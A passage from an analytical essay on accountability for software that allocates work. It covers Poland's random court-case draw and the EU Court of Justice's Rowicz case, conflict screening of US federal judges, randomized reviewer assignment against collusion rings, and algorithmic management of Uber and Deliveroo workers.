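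In the meantime, Poland's Supreme Audit Office had examined the project. Mazur quotes its conclusion that the ministry had not launched all of the system's functions and that, by the end of the audit, the project had not achieved its aim of random and even allocation. The finding is serious because the program was already assigning real cases, but in the passage Mazur quotes, the office describes incomplete work and does not accuse anyone of fixing a draw.

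After the ruling, the ministry published 46 pages of text and diagrams. Jan Żankowski, an engineer who reviewed them for Moje Państwo Foundation, thought a programmer could write a working version of the system from them. But he noted that they omitted the inputs for each draw, such as the list of judges and their coefficients, so outsiders could not tell whether the ministry had followed its own description. Somebody might have altered the running code or repeated a draw until the desired name came up, and publishing the source code would not rule out either. He wanted the random numbers to come from a public source, such as the national lottery or share prices, to help outsiders verify a draw. He also asked who controls the "Exclude from the draw" slider and under what rules.

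That last question is the most useful in his review. A fault in the code would affect every court in the country and could leave a pattern that someone might find, while the slider can affect one case on one morning. The foundation later sued for a report on all the draws so far, and the case was still pending before the Supreme Administrative Court in September 2021.

Publishing the description did not end the mistrust. Wachowiec and Kalisz (2025) interviewed judges, lawyers and technical experts for *Digitalising Justice*, a background study commissioned by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. Judges valued SLPS but complained of uneven workloads in small courts. Lawyers doubted that they could verify its results, and an independent IT expert said that restricted access to bulk data made public scrutiny difficult. Some interviewees feared that unclear rules could let someone control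 allocation manually. Nearly four years after the ministry published the description, there were still calls for it to disclose the algorithm. These may have been calls for the source code, or perhaps the 46-page technical description is of little use to lawyers who want to know why a case went to a particular judge.

### Testing a draw by its results

Outsiders who cannot inspect a draw can still look for patterns in its results. Moje Państwo Foundation mentions media reports that SLPS had assigned the same judge several times in politically sensitive trials of the same person. Such reports are hard to interpret because repeat assignments also happen by chance. In a division of ten equally weighted judges, a defendant's second case has a 10% chance of going to the same judge as the first, and there is a 1% chance that the second and third both will. If only three judges were in the pool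 each time, the chances are 33% and 11%, so a repeat would not be surprising. Across a whole country, even the less likely coincidences will happen, and journalists will write about the ones that involve politicians.

Brazil's Supreme Court assigns cases to its justices with a closed-source program that supposedly draws at random while taking their caseloads into account. Neither the public nor the parties know how it works. Statisticians have proposed a model for assessing whether such assignments are random and applied it to the court. They were inspired by clinical trials, in which nobody should be able to choose which patients get the new drug.

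A test of this kind generally compares the number of cases each judge received with the number she should have received under the stated rule. It can expose a faulty generator, or show that one type of case reaches the same judge too often. But the tester must decide how to treat absences and weights. If she accepts the official absence list, seven false entries make a skewed result look normal, but if she ignores the list, honest absences look like manipulation. She may also miss one rigged draw among thousands of fair ones, and one is enough for a corrupt litigant. Statistical tests are therefore better at catching a biased program than a dishonest official. They also require data on many draws, which the expert in Wachowiec and Kalisz's study found difficult to get in Poland.

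### A hundred cases back in the draw

One Polish redraw produced a plainly lopsided result. In 2024, SLPS assigned two appeals at the Regional Court in Warsaw to the same judge. She later moved to another division, and the court's college released her from 100 cases, including these two. According to TVN24's *Sprawa odsunięcia sędzi. Opinia rzecznika TSUE*, the judge had asked to be released, and the college gave no reasons for its decision. wPolityce's *Rzecznik TSUE uznał losowy przydział spraw sędziom za poprawny* adds that the head of the division had the cases put back into the draw.

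SLPS gave 56 of the 100 cases to Aneta Łazarska, one of the 17 judges taking part, according to *Sprawa sędzi Anety Łazarskiej i sądowego totolotka pod lupą Trybunału Sprawiedliwości UE* in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita. She asked the court's president to spread the work evenly, and the president refused.

If all 17 had had an equal chance in each draw, Łazarska would have received about six cases, and more than a dozen would have been very unusual. Chance alone cannot plausibly explain 56. If the draws were independent of each other, she must have been about twenty times as likely to get each case as the average of her colleagues. That does not prove misconduct. A program designed to even out workloads over time could send most of a large batch to whoever had the fewest recorded cases, and a wrong figure for her existing load could have the same effect. But the draw for those 100 cases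 was far from even. An insider who knew the figures might have been able to predict where most of the cases would go, and so could have influenced the outcome by choosing when to put them back.

In February 2025 Łazarska referred the matter to the EU's Court of Justice, which registered it as C-159/25 under the invented name *Rowicz*. She asked whether a court is still an independent and impartial tribunal, previously established by law, if its judge received the case in this way (Official Journal of the European Union, *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sąd Okręgowy w Warszawie (Poland)*, 2025). Her three main complaints were that the college had released the first judge arbitrarily and against the national criteria, that the replacement came from a generator that a government minister had developed and whose source code nobody could examine, and that the new judge had no legal remedy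 against the reassignment.

The questions also cite a passage from the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act on software that assists judges. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* doubts that a random number generator counts as AI, and notes that the Act did not apply to these events anyway.

Advocate General Dean Spielmann, who advises the court but cannot bind it, said in his Opinion of 19 March 2026 that the fault lay in what people had done before the draw. In his view, EU law does not allow a body such as the college to take cases from a judge if national law sets no criteria for doing so and requires no reasons. He considered the judge's consent irrelevant because it may result from pressure, a superior's expectations or collusion. As EU Law Radar notes, a draw that follows an improper removal "launders the irregularity", since the parties see only the random part.

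Spielmann did not object to random allocation by software, provided that safeguards prevent arbitrary use and undue interference. He did not think the secrecy of the source code showed such interference. He thought that publishing the algorithm and the draw reports made the system transparent enough, and he regarded the minister's powers over it as general and organisational.

Spielmann's reasoning is convincing on the withdrawal of cases but less so on transparency. The published algorithm shows how the program should behave, and a draw report gives the result. Neither would have helped the tenant's lawyer unless the report also showed which judges were left out and who had excluded them. His standard could be read to require this, because falsely recording a judge as absent is as much an undue interference as an unexplained release.

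He also thought that a judge need not have a right to challenge the reassignment of her cases if a court can review it in the proceedings themselves, either at a party's request or on its own initiative. That seems right in principle, since the right to a lawful judge protects the parties, but in practice they may struggle to use that right. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Wyrok Trybunału (czwarta izba) z dnia 14 listopada 2024 r* (2025) concerns an earlier Polish case about a provision that barred parties from relying on breaches of the allocation rules on appeal. Under such a bar, a party could discover that the draw was unfair and be unable to do anything about it.

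The Court of Justice gave judgment in *Rowicz* on 15 October 2026. Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026) reports that the Court held that the redrawn panel counts as an independent and impartial tribunal previously established by law, even though the judge could not contest the reassignment. The Court also stated that SLPS should operate on transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and interference by unauthorised people. Its positions on the software and the judge's remedy are close to what Spielmann proposed.

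The result for the panel is more lenient than his criticism of the college might have suggested. However, the ruling as reported concerns a judge who was released at her own request, and a court that takes cases from an unwilling judge should not assume the same treatment. The finding that the panel was lawful also does not explain why one judge out of 17 received more than half of the cases, since the Court of Justice was not there to audit the draw. That explanation would have to come from the ministry, which has the program, or from the Warsaw court, whose staff know what went into it.

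### Drawing only the reporting judge

On 30 September 2025, while *Rowicz* was pending, the Polish justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, issued an ordinance that reduced the role of chance in assigning cases heard by three judges. SLPS had previously drawn the whole panel. Under the ordinance it draws only the reporting judge, who leads preparation of the case, and people select the other two. The Brussels Signal headline about the end of random selection is therefore an exaggeration.

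Żurek's reasons were mostly practical. In a recorded statement quoted in 300Polityka's *Żurek* (2025), he said that drawing all three judges had caused chaos. The same judge could end up on several panels and have to run between hearings, so cases took longer. Citing IT specialists, he also claimed that SLPS had never been as neutral as it looked, because one person in the ministry could determine which judge got which case. He said judges had nicknamed the system "ziobrolotek", after the former minister Zbigniew Ziobro and the Polish word for a lottery.

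The scheduling problem is easy to believe. A program that draws three judges separately for every case will create panels that cannot all sit on the same day, and a division that works in fixed groups of three avoids this. The claim about the ministry is much more serious, but Żurek's statement offers no support for it beyond what the specialists say. If it is true, the remedy seems to be to take that power away from the ministry, and the program could still draw all three judges.

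His critics focus on who selects the judges. Brussels Signal quotes a prediction by the Association of Polish Judges, which it describes as a group of allies of the former PiS government, that allies of the court's president will form the majority on every panel and that no judgment will surprise the government any longer. The minister appoints the court presidents, and about two weeks before the ordinance Żurek dismissed 25 of them and installed his own choices. Ziobro accused him of wanting trusted people in place so that he could decide the verdicts. The timing makes that complaint harder to dismiss, although Ziobro has an obvious interest in making it.

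The two sides also describe the new power differently. Brussels Signal writes that the presidents can choose the two judges at their discretion. Żurek says the head of the division chooses them under a clear procedure, which the president sets and the court's college reviews.

The way a panel's members are chosen could decide cases. Suppose that three of the division's ten judges sympathise with the government. If a program draws all three seats at random with equal odds, the sympathisers will have a majority on about 18% of panels. If the head of the division may freely pick the reporting judge's two colleagues, she can give the sympathisers a majority every time, whoever the reporting judge is. But if the procedure fixes in advance who sits with whom, for instance by a rota for the whole year, she has no choice in individual cases. Assessing the ordinance therefore requires looking at each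 court's written procedure and how often its staff depart from it. Under the ENCJ standards, courts should have established criteria and record their reasons for departures, whether they use a rota or a random draw.

wPolityce, a news site hostile to the minister, argued that Spielmann's Opinion demolished the case for the ordinance. That does not follow. He concluded that EU law permits random allocation, and a finding that something is permitted does not make it compulsory.

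The ordinance may be invalid under Polish law. wPolityce reports that the Constitutional Tribunal found it contrary to statute and the constitution, and that President Karol Nawrocki called it a flagrant act of lawlessness. But the government does not recognise the Tribunal, and XYZ's *ECJ ruling* reports that the EU's Court of Justice has held that the Tribunal is not an independent and impartial court. In Bovens's terms, Żurek is an identifiable actor, but there is no forum whose judgement both sides would accept. A litigant who suspects that someone packed her panel probably has a better chance if she objects in her own case than if she challenges the ordinance, as long as the division recorded why it chose those two judges.

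## When software screens for conflicts of interest, who answers for what it misses?

A random draw can still give a case to a judge who owns part of one of the parties. Conflict-of-interest screening is meant to prevent this by comparing the parties to a matter with each decision-maker's declared interests. The US federal courts have required it since 2006, using a program that matches names without machine learning.

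Under a 1974 law, a federal judge may not hear a case if she knows that she, her spouse or a minor child has any financial interest in a party, even one share. A judge who didn't know about the share may still be to blame, because the law also requires her to stay informed about her own finances and make a reasonable effort to learn about her family's.

### The judge's list and the court's program

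According to Northeastern University's *Federal judges' financial conflicts add to mistrust of the judicial system*, the courts introduced the software after a Washington Post investigation in 2006 found a series of ethics violations. That September the Judicial Conference (2006), the federal courts' policymaking body, made screening mandatory everywhere except the Supreme Court. The current version of the policy, in the U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy* (2022), works like this:

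1. The judge draws up a "recusal list" of the financial interests that would disqualify her, and she or her staff enter it into the court's database.
2. The parties tell the court who they are and which companies own them. The court enters this information or has the parties do so.
3. The program compares the two sets of names when a case is assigned, when a party joins it, when the judge updates her list, and at least once a week.
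4. If the program finds a possible match, the court notifies the judge or someone she has designated.
5. The judge decides whether there really is a conflict. If there is, she either withdraws from the case (recusal) or disposes of the interest.
6. Twice a year she reviews her list and signs a certificate that it includes every financial conflict known to her.

The certificate was added later. Under the 2006 text, judges were to review their lists "at regular intervals" but did not have to sign anything.

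Both versions describe the software as an addition to the judge's personal review of her cases. The current one calls each judge "ultimately responsible" for identifying and avoiding conflicts, so the lack of an alert doesn't excuse her. Unlike the judges in the Polish draws, who knew nothing about how cases reached them, an American judge supplies the data, receives the warning and can correct the result. She is therefore an obvious person to ask about a missed conflict, though sometimes others could have caught it too.

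### Three ways to miss a match

Suppose a judge owns shares in an invented company, Halden Energy, and a lawsuit against its subsidiary, Halden Pipelines, arrives at her court.

In the first version of the story, the judge's list contains "Halden Energy", the lawsuit names "Halden Pipelines", and the program matches only identical names. The subsidiary's lawyers can prevent the error by naming its parent company in their filings. If they do, the clerk's office can prevent it by entering the parent's name. If the clerk does that too and the program still fails, perhaps because one entry uses "Corp." and the other "Corporation", whoever designed the matching is at fault. The judge could have caught the problem at any stage by reading the filing.

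In the second version, the judge has no Halden shares when the case arrives, but her broker buys some for her two months later. The program checks her old list every week and correctly finds no Halden shares on it. Only the judge or the broker could have prevented this. He could have told her about the purchase, or she could have asked him to tell her when he bought shares.

In the third, the shares are in her husband's retirement account, and she believes such accounts don't count. No matching program can find an interest that nobody has entered. The certificate doesn't help much either, since it covers only the conflicts she knows about, so she can sign it in good faith. Better training might have helped. Judge Jennifer Elrod told Congress on behalf of the Judicial Conference, in *Written Testimony of The Honorable Jennifer Walker Elrod* (2021), that judges must list stocks in accounts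 a financial adviser manages for them, although they can usually ignore what a mutual fund holds.

### What the Wall Street Journal found

*131 federal judges broke law* (2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, identified 131 judges who had heard 685 cases since 2010 involving companies in which they or their families owned stock. The reporters compared the holdings on about 700 judges' financial disclosure forms for 2010 to 2018 with tens of thousands of civil cases. They left out the Supreme Court, bankruptcy judges and magistrate judges.

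*The Wall Street Journal launched a massive investigation into federal judges' financials* (2022) describes how a search for the drug company Johnson & Johnson could turn up a lawsuit between two people named Johnson. The reporters spent months checking such matches by hand. Courts that loosen their matching to catch more subsidiaries will also get false matches, and someone will have to sort them from the real ones.

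Judge Edgardo Ramos in New York owned between $15,001 and $50,000 of Exxon stock while handling a dispute between an Exxon unit and an insurer, TIG. He confirmed a $25 million arbitration award to the unit and added $8 million in interest. His recusal list named Exxon Mobil Corp., but the unit's name included the extra word "oil," and a court official said the screening software relied on exact matches. The unit had told the court at the outset that it was an Exxon subsidiary so that the judge could consider whether to withdraw.

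Ramos could have read that filing. But in 2006 the Judicial Conference had already instructed the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which develops the software, to look into "more sophisticated matching mechanisms." The 2022 policy repeats the instruction in nearly the same words. Although the policy makes the judge ultimately responsible, the Administrative Office should have to explain why a single extra word could still make the program miss a conflict.

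Judge Emily Marks in Alabama bought Wells Fargo stock about two weeks after receiving a foreclosure case against the bank, and dismissed the case the next month. Judge Julia Smith Gibbons wrote an appeal ruling in Ford's favour after her husband's adviser had bought Ford stock for his retirement account. She said she had mistakenly believed that the account didn't require her to withdraw. Other judges blamed their clerks, or misspellings on their lists. Judge Rodney Gilstrap in Texas, who had the most conflicts, at 138 cases, thought he could stay on cases that needed little or no work from him and cases where the stock was in a trust for his wife. Legal-ethics experts told the Journal he was wrong about both.

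In at least 18 instances, a judge withdrew and the case went to a second judge who also had a conflict but kept it. One was an injured motorist's suit against the insurer Allstate. Assigning a replacement judge is also an allocation decision, so it needs the same conflict check as the original assignment.

The Journal also reported that about two-thirds of the judges' rulings on contested motions favoured their financial interests (94 in favour, 27 against and 24 mixed). Without a comparison, these figures are weak evidence of bias, because large companies may well win most such motions before judges who own none of their stock.

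### Was it a 99.97% success?

Chief Justice John Roberts replied in the Supreme Court's *2021 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary*. He accepted that the judges had broken an ethics rule, but compared the 685 cases with the roughly 2.5 million civil suits that reached the district courts over the same nine years. The violations were under 0.03% of that total, which he called "a 99.97% compliance rate". He also said that 83 of the 131 judges had only one or two lapses, which were probably oversights.

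The percentage is misleading because most of those 2.5 million cases could not have produced a violation of this kind, as the judge owned no stock in any party. The violations should be compared with the cases in which a judge did have a disqualifying interest, but nobody can count those cases nationwide because judges seldom publish their reasons for withdrawing. As a rough indication, Janis Sammartino, a judge in California, withdrew from at least 10 cases because of her family's stocks and heard 54 that she should not have heard.

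By Roberts's count, 83 judges had at most two lapses each, so together they account for no more than 166 of the 685 cases. The other 48 judges must account for at least 519, or about three-quarters of the total. Repeated misses by the same judge suggest a misunderstanding of the rules or a faulty conflict list rather than an isolated mistake. Roberts acknowledged that judges with multiple violations revealed a more serious problem with ethics training.

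He wrote that "Computers cannot be blamed for errors judges and their clerical staffs have made", but he wanted the systems improved so that they would recognise a company by its name, its subsidiaries or its stock ticker symbol. The Administrative Office was readier to blame the software. Its statement, quoted in the ABA Journal's *131 federal judges oversaw cases involving companies*, attributed the cases to "inadvertent mistakes, flaws in software and simple human error".

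### What happened to the cases

After the Journal contacted them, 56 judges told their clerks to notify the parties in 329 lawsuits. Elrod explained that under the procedure, the judge discloses the facts, the parties decide what to ask for, and a court without that judge decides what happens next.

The results varied. In the Exxon case, the clerk's letter said that the stock had not affected the judge's decisions but would have required him to withdraw, according to a court order in Justia's *ExxonMobil Oil Corporation v. TIG Insurance Company* (2021). TIG asked for the judgment to be set aside, but a new judge refused. Justia's *ExxonMobil Oil Corporation v. TIG Insurance Company* (2022) reports that the appeal court upheld that refusal because the dispute raised only questions of law and a judge without a conflict had considered them afresh. It reversed part of the interest award on other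 grounds. Two years later, the same appeal court was stricter in a case against Bank of America, throwing out the judgment because the judge's wife had owned stock in a defendant while he presided, even though she had disposed of it, according to LexisNexis' *September 2024 Newsletter for US Courts* (2024).

The judges mostly faced embarrassment. The Journal found no judge in modern times who had lost office solely for having a financial interest in a party. Congress passed a law in 2022 to give the public quicker access to judges' financial disclosures, and the Judicial Conference tightened its policy the same year. In the D.C. Circuit, under the Judicial Council's *Mandatory Conflict Screening Implementation Plan*, judges send their certificates to the council, which is the circuit's governing body. Chief judges report every year which judges don't use the software and which conflicts it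 failed to identify. A judge who violates the plan may face discipline.

In Bovens's terms, the council is a forum with the power to impose consequences, and it can now learn about missed matches without waiting for a newspaper to report them. The parties are worse off than the council because the plan keeps recusal lists confidential, and in 1999 the Judicial Conference rejected a proposal to encourage courts to keep lists that litigants could request. A party who discovers a conflict must usually ask the judge herself to withdraw. At a hearing published as the House Judiciary Committee's *Judicial Ethics and Transparency* (2022), the committee's chairman recalled earlier testimony that lawyers were afraid to make such requests and that a different judge should decide them. Having a different judge decide seems a sensible reform, because the judge would then have to answer to someone in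 the case itself.

### Judges who teach

Sometimes the software misses an interest because a judge has decided that it doesn't count. In *Conflict U*, a July report for the campaign group Fix the Court, Roth and Marotta (2025) compared financial disclosures and law-school web pages with court records. They named 24 federal judges who taught part-time at law schools and had not withdrawn from cases involving the schools' parent universities, more than 70 cases in all.

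They accept that some of these judges may have had the law school on their recusal lists. But a list that says "Moritz College of Law" will not match a lawsuit against Ohio State University, which the college is part of. When Amy Coney Barrett was an appeals judge, she listed both Notre Dame and its law school, so her court's software would not assign her a case if either was a party.

Whether the 24 judges did anything wrong is disputed. Under the judiciary's guidance, a judge who teaches should consider the size of the university, the law school's independence and the nature of the case. In 2023 a federal appeal court held that part-time teaching at a university's law school does not by itself require a judge to withdraw from the university's cases, and cited three other appeal courts that agreed. Roth and Marotta think this is absurd, especially where the university pays the judge. Their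 argument is strongest for paid teachers, but a judge who followed the guidance and the case law can at least give a reason for leaving the university off her list, unlike judges who forgot about their Exxon shares.

The count of 24 also doesn't show how common the practice is, because Fix the Court set out to find 25 judges and stopped when it had them (*Two More Points on Conflict U*, 2025). One of the 25 then withdrew from a case and came off the list. Marotta later found several teaching judges who do withdraw (*Update to "Conflict U"*, 2025).

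The report had some effect. One of the judges it named, Michael Watson, teaches at Ohio State's law school, and his wife's business pays the university a 12% royalty on merchandise with its trademarks. By December 2025 he was asking the parties in cases involving the university whether he should withdraw, according to *That's an FTC Win* (Roth and Marotta, 2025). Asking is better than silence, but a party that wants him to withdraw has the awkward task of telling him directly that it doesn't trust him. Fix the Court's other proposal avoids this. Chief judges already have to approve their colleagues' teaching jobs, and they could make sure at the same time that the university goes on the recusal list, so that a second named person would share responsibility if it were left off.

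### The Supreme Court buys in

The Supreme Court had no automated screening until 17 February 2026, when it announced a system of its own. The court's IT staff built the program with its legal and clerk's offices. Howe reports in *Supreme Court updates recusals process* that the program compares the parties and lawyers in a case with lists that each justice's office draws up, and that those offices will continue their existing checks.

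The Supreme Court (2026) changed its filing rules, effective 16 March, to provide the information the program needs. Petitions must list every party in the court below, with ticker symbols, unless the case's title already names them all. The other side must supply any missing names. Companies must also give the ticker symbols of their parent companies and of any listed company that owns 10% or more of their stock.

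These rules address the Exxon problem because a subsidiary, which usually has no ticker symbol of its own, would have to give its parent's. A symbol also leaves less room for variant spellings. Parties would still not have to name an owner with a 9% stake, and a justice's list must contain the symbol or something the program can connect to it. The fuller party lists should help with another kind of late discovery. In January 2026 Justice Samuel Alito withdrew from an oil companies' case less than a week before the hearing. A company whose stock he owned had said it would not take part in the Supreme Court proceedings, but it was still a party in the lower-court case.

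Lawyers mostly complied from the start. Fix the Court's *Are SCOTUS Filers Following the New Stock Disclosure Rules?* (2026) found at least six petitions and two responses with ticker symbols two weeks in, each in a slightly different format. Apple's lawyer left the symbol out of a response and didn't reply when the group asked him why. The group also hopes the system will reduce unnecessary withdrawals. Alito had recently stepped aside from two petitions involving Johnson & Johnson, although he had sold his shares two years earlier. But if his office doesn't remove such entries from his list, the software will still flag the old conflict.

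Critics object mainly to the lack of enforcement. Reuters' *U.S. Supreme Court adopts technology to help identify conflicts of interest* (2026) reports that the justices decide for themselves whether to withdraw from a case, and that their 2023 ethics code has no enforcement mechanism. Gabe Roth of Fix the Court called the software "somewhat positive" but would rather the justices owned no stocks. By his group's count, only Roberts and Alito still do, so selling those holdings would remove most of the stock conflicts the software is meant to find.

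The objection is right about accountability, but the software can still be useful. A justice who forgot about a shareholding will probably withdraw after seeing an alert, without any enforcement, though one who disagrees with the alert can stay on the case. The Judicial Conference's screening policy doesn't apply to the Supreme Court, so no circuit council receives a certificate or a report of missed conflicts. The justice is responsible for the decision but has no superior who can demand an explanation.

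### One program that allocates and screens

A large machine-learning conference receives thousands of papers and has to find several expert reviewers for each one quickly, so a single program both assigns the papers and screens out reviewers with conflicts of interest.

The program starts from a similarity score for every possible pairing of a paper with a reviewer. Part of the score usually comes from a machine-learning model that compares the paper's text with the reviewer's own publications. Another part often comes from bids, in which reviewers say which papers they would like to review. The next step involves no learning. If $S_{pr}$ is the score for paper $p$ and reviewer $r$, and $x_{pr}$ is 1 if the reviewer gets the paper and 0 if not, the program chooses the assignment that maximises

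$$\sum_{p}\sum_{r} S_{pr}\,x_{pr}$$

subject to three conditions. Every paper gets the required number of reviewers, no reviewer gets more than an agreed number of papers, and $x_{pr}=0$ wherever there is a declared conflict.

The screening depends entirely on that last condition, so it works only if the conference knows about the conflict. OpenReview, a platform many of these conferences use, can infer some conflicts from shared employers and recent joint papers, but it can't detect a private agreement between two researchers who have never worked together.

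Michael Littman described how people exploit this in *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (2021). The members of a collusion ring tell each other the titles of their supposedly anonymous papers, hide their connections, bid for one another's work and write glowing reviews. The optimisation helps them because a high bid raises the similarity score, and a program that maximises the total score will tend to give the paper to the person who wants it most. Better name-matching would not stop them, since they deliberately keep these conflicts out of the data.

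### Limiting the odds of any pairing

One defence is to make the assignment partly random. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) replaces the yes-or-no choice with a probability for each pairing of reviewer and paper, and lets the organisers set a maximum, $q$. The program maximises expected total similarity while keeping every probability at or below $q$, then draws an assignment with those probabilities. A reviewer who has made himself look like the ideal match for a friend's paper can no longer be sure of getting it.

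Limiting the probability of each assignment can make reviewers a worse match for their papers. Suppose there are two papers and two reviewers, each of whom reviews one paper. One reviewer has a similarity score of 0.9 for the first paper and 0.6 for the second, and the other reviewer's scores are reversed. The best assignment has a total similarity of 1.8, and the opposite assignment has a total of 1.2. With a maximum probability of 50%, the program has to choose between the two with equal probability, so the expected total falls to 1.5, or 83% of the best.

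A real conference loses less because most papers have several suitable reviewers. Using data from the 2018 ICLR conference, Jecmen and colleagues capped the chance of any pairing at 50% and still kept over 90% of the best possible similarity. Under that cap, a paper that needs three reviewers must have at least six candidates, and in a narrow specialism the fifth and sixth may not know the subject well.

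The cap also applies to each pairing of reviewer and paper, not to the ring as a whole. If two members bid for a friend's paper and each has a 50% chance of getting it, the chance that at least one gets it is 75% if the assignments are independent, and could be higher if they are not. A large ring therefore keeps much of its advantage, although it can no longer rely on a particular member reviewing a particular paper.

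AAAI, a large general AI conference, used the method to randomise its assignments in 2022, and OpenReview's matching software offers a randomised option. Using data from AAAI and a smaller workshop, Saveski, Jecmen, Shah and Ugander estimated in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) that randomisation lowered the quality of reviews only marginally. They judged quality by the reviewers' own ratings of their expertise and confidence. Those ratings are a rough measure, and a colluding reviewer has a strong incentive to claim expertise, but the result weakens the main argument against a cap.

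### What the chairs answer for

The US courts can reasonably place the final responsibility on the judge, since she is best placed to know what she owns and usually has no wish to hide it. A conference can't rely on its reviewers in the same way, because in a collusion ring the people who know about the conflict are the ones concealing it. The colluders are to blame for the deception, but the programme chairs, the researchers who run the selection of papers, have to answer for how easy it was to carry out.

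The chairs decide how much weight a bid carries, how many years of joint papers count as a conflict, and whether and at what level to cap the probabilities. Since Littman's article, they can hardly say they had no reason to expect a collusion ring, and by Thompson's standard an official who could foresee that kind of failure cannot plead ignorance of the individual case. Unlike chairs who considered a 50% cap and rejected it because their field had too few experts, chairs who left the software on its default settings have given no explanation that others can assess.

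It is less clear who would question the chairs. An author whose paper was rejected sees the reviews but normally not the reviewers' names, and cannot tell whether a friend helped get a rival's paper accepted. The conference's board can question the chairs, but chairs often serve for only one year, and their successors may be running the program by the time someone exposes a collusion ring.

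## What happens to a chain of command when software hands out the work?

In a delivery firm or an army, whoever assigns a task is usually also a superior in the chain of command, the line through which orders pass down and reports pass up. Handing out work is only part of that person's job. In a court, by contrast, the clerk who runs the draw that assigns cases does not give judges orders.

A dispatcher who hands out work can also explain orders, hear objections, take reports and answer to a superior. Suppose she sends a courier across town on an icy night. He asks why the parcel can't wait until morning, and she tells him it is medicine. He says his brakes are worn, so she gives the job to a colleague with a van. The colleague calls to report a closed bridge, and the dispatcher warns the other drivers. The next morning her manager asks why the medicine came late, and she has to answer.

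If a program assigns the parcel instead, some of this remains. The app can display the word "medicine" if somebody has entered it. The courier can press "decline", but nobody will learn about his brakes unless the app gives him somewhere to mention them and a person reads what he writes. Reports increase, because his phone sends his position and delivery times all night, but most of them may go into the next calculation without anyone seeing them. The program can't answer to a superior, so that duty falls on whoever runs it, and she may never hear about the brakes.

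### From a ride request to the next offer

Uber and Lyft have automated nearly all of a traditional manager's functions, except tasks such as resolving some conflicts and complaints, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Algorithmic Management*. Uber still maintains that its drivers are independent entrepreneurs, which would mean it has no chain of command over them. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to treat them all as employees, although a lower court had done so (Eurofound, *Uber ruling Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers*, 2026). The same software assigns a driver's rides whether or not he is legally an employee, though his status affects whether he gets sick pay.

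Uber's program uses "batched matching". It collects the requests and free drivers in an area over a short interval and looks for the best overall set of pairings, rather than immediately giving each passenger the nearest driver. Suppose Ana is two minutes from one passenger and three minutes from another, while Ben is four minutes from the first and nine from the second. If Ana takes the passenger nearest to her, Ben has a nine-minute drive to the other, and the total is 11 minutes. If they swap, the total is seven. Ana therefore loses the closer ride for a reason she couldn't work out from her phone, though a human dispatcher could have explained it in a sentence. The pairing requires no machine learning, but the travel times and prices it uses may come from learned models. WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that drivers who later sued Uber asked for information about this matching, its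 "upfront pricing" and their average ratings.

A worker's ratings on past jobs can affect how much work he gets next. Suppose a platform offers fewer rides to drivers whose average rating falls below 4.6 out of 5. A driver with 50 ratings averaging 4.7 gets three one-star ratings during a week of roadworks, and his average drops to about 4.49. With fewer rides, he takes longer to earn the good ratings that would raise it. A manager who knew about the roadworks could ignore that week's ratings, but the program will count them unless someone has written an exception.

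In Italy, the food-delivery company Deliveroo let riders with better scores book their shifts earlier, which left the others with whatever remained. Missing a booked shift lowered a rider's score, with no exception for illness or strikes. In December 2020 a court in Bologna held that this discriminated against riders.

Deliveroo's system treated all absences alike, with narrow exceptions such as an accident at work or a fault in the app. The court took those exceptions as evidence that the company could consider reasons when it wanted to. That reasoning seems right and applies well beyond Deliveroo. A supervisor who punished a rider for striking would know what she was doing, and the rider could name her. At Deliveroo, whoever wrote the rule made the same decision for every rider in advance by leaving strikes off the list of exceptions, and no supervisor needed to know that a strike had happened.

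### Two employees in the risk team

Workers most want a human superior for decisions about dismissal. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three linked cases, two against Uber and one against Ola, another ride-hailing company. One Uber case concerned four drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. The other two cases were about access to data.

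Uber said that its software only detected signs of fraud. A specialised team then investigated, and two of its employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the district court accepted this as meaningful human involvement, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. The Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Turner (2023), a barrister who assisted the drivers. It therefore treated the dismissals as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR.

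Uber's process requires two reviewers to agree, which should lead to fewer false accusations than relying on one. But if both see only the same flag and the same trip data, they will often make the same mistake. Talking to the driver, who can explain a detour or a cancelled trip, would probably help more than adding a third reviewer.

The court also looked at decisions short of dismissal. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands Uber Ola found to violate drivers rights* lists the decisions the court treated as automated across the cases: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating the probability of fraud and deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud. Drivers were entitled to information about the logic behind these decisions and to a meaningful human review if they objected.

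The drivers took longer to get the explanation than to win the right to it. Uber argued that it needed to protect trade secrets, Personnel Today reports. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not complied with the order to explain the dismissals of two of the drivers. The court set the penalty at €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, from the drivers' union ADCU.

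A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over events between 2018 and 2022. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. It covered suspensions for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority found no human involvement in these decisions, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that received the complaints.

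Uber has appealed. It says it stopped automatically suspending drivers for suspected fraud in 2021 and deactivating them over ratings in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). It also denies ever automating a permanent deactivation and says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, as Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία* reports. That figure is relevant to whether the fine is proportionate, but it leaves out drivers who lost income while the software's fraud suspensions kept them from their accounts.

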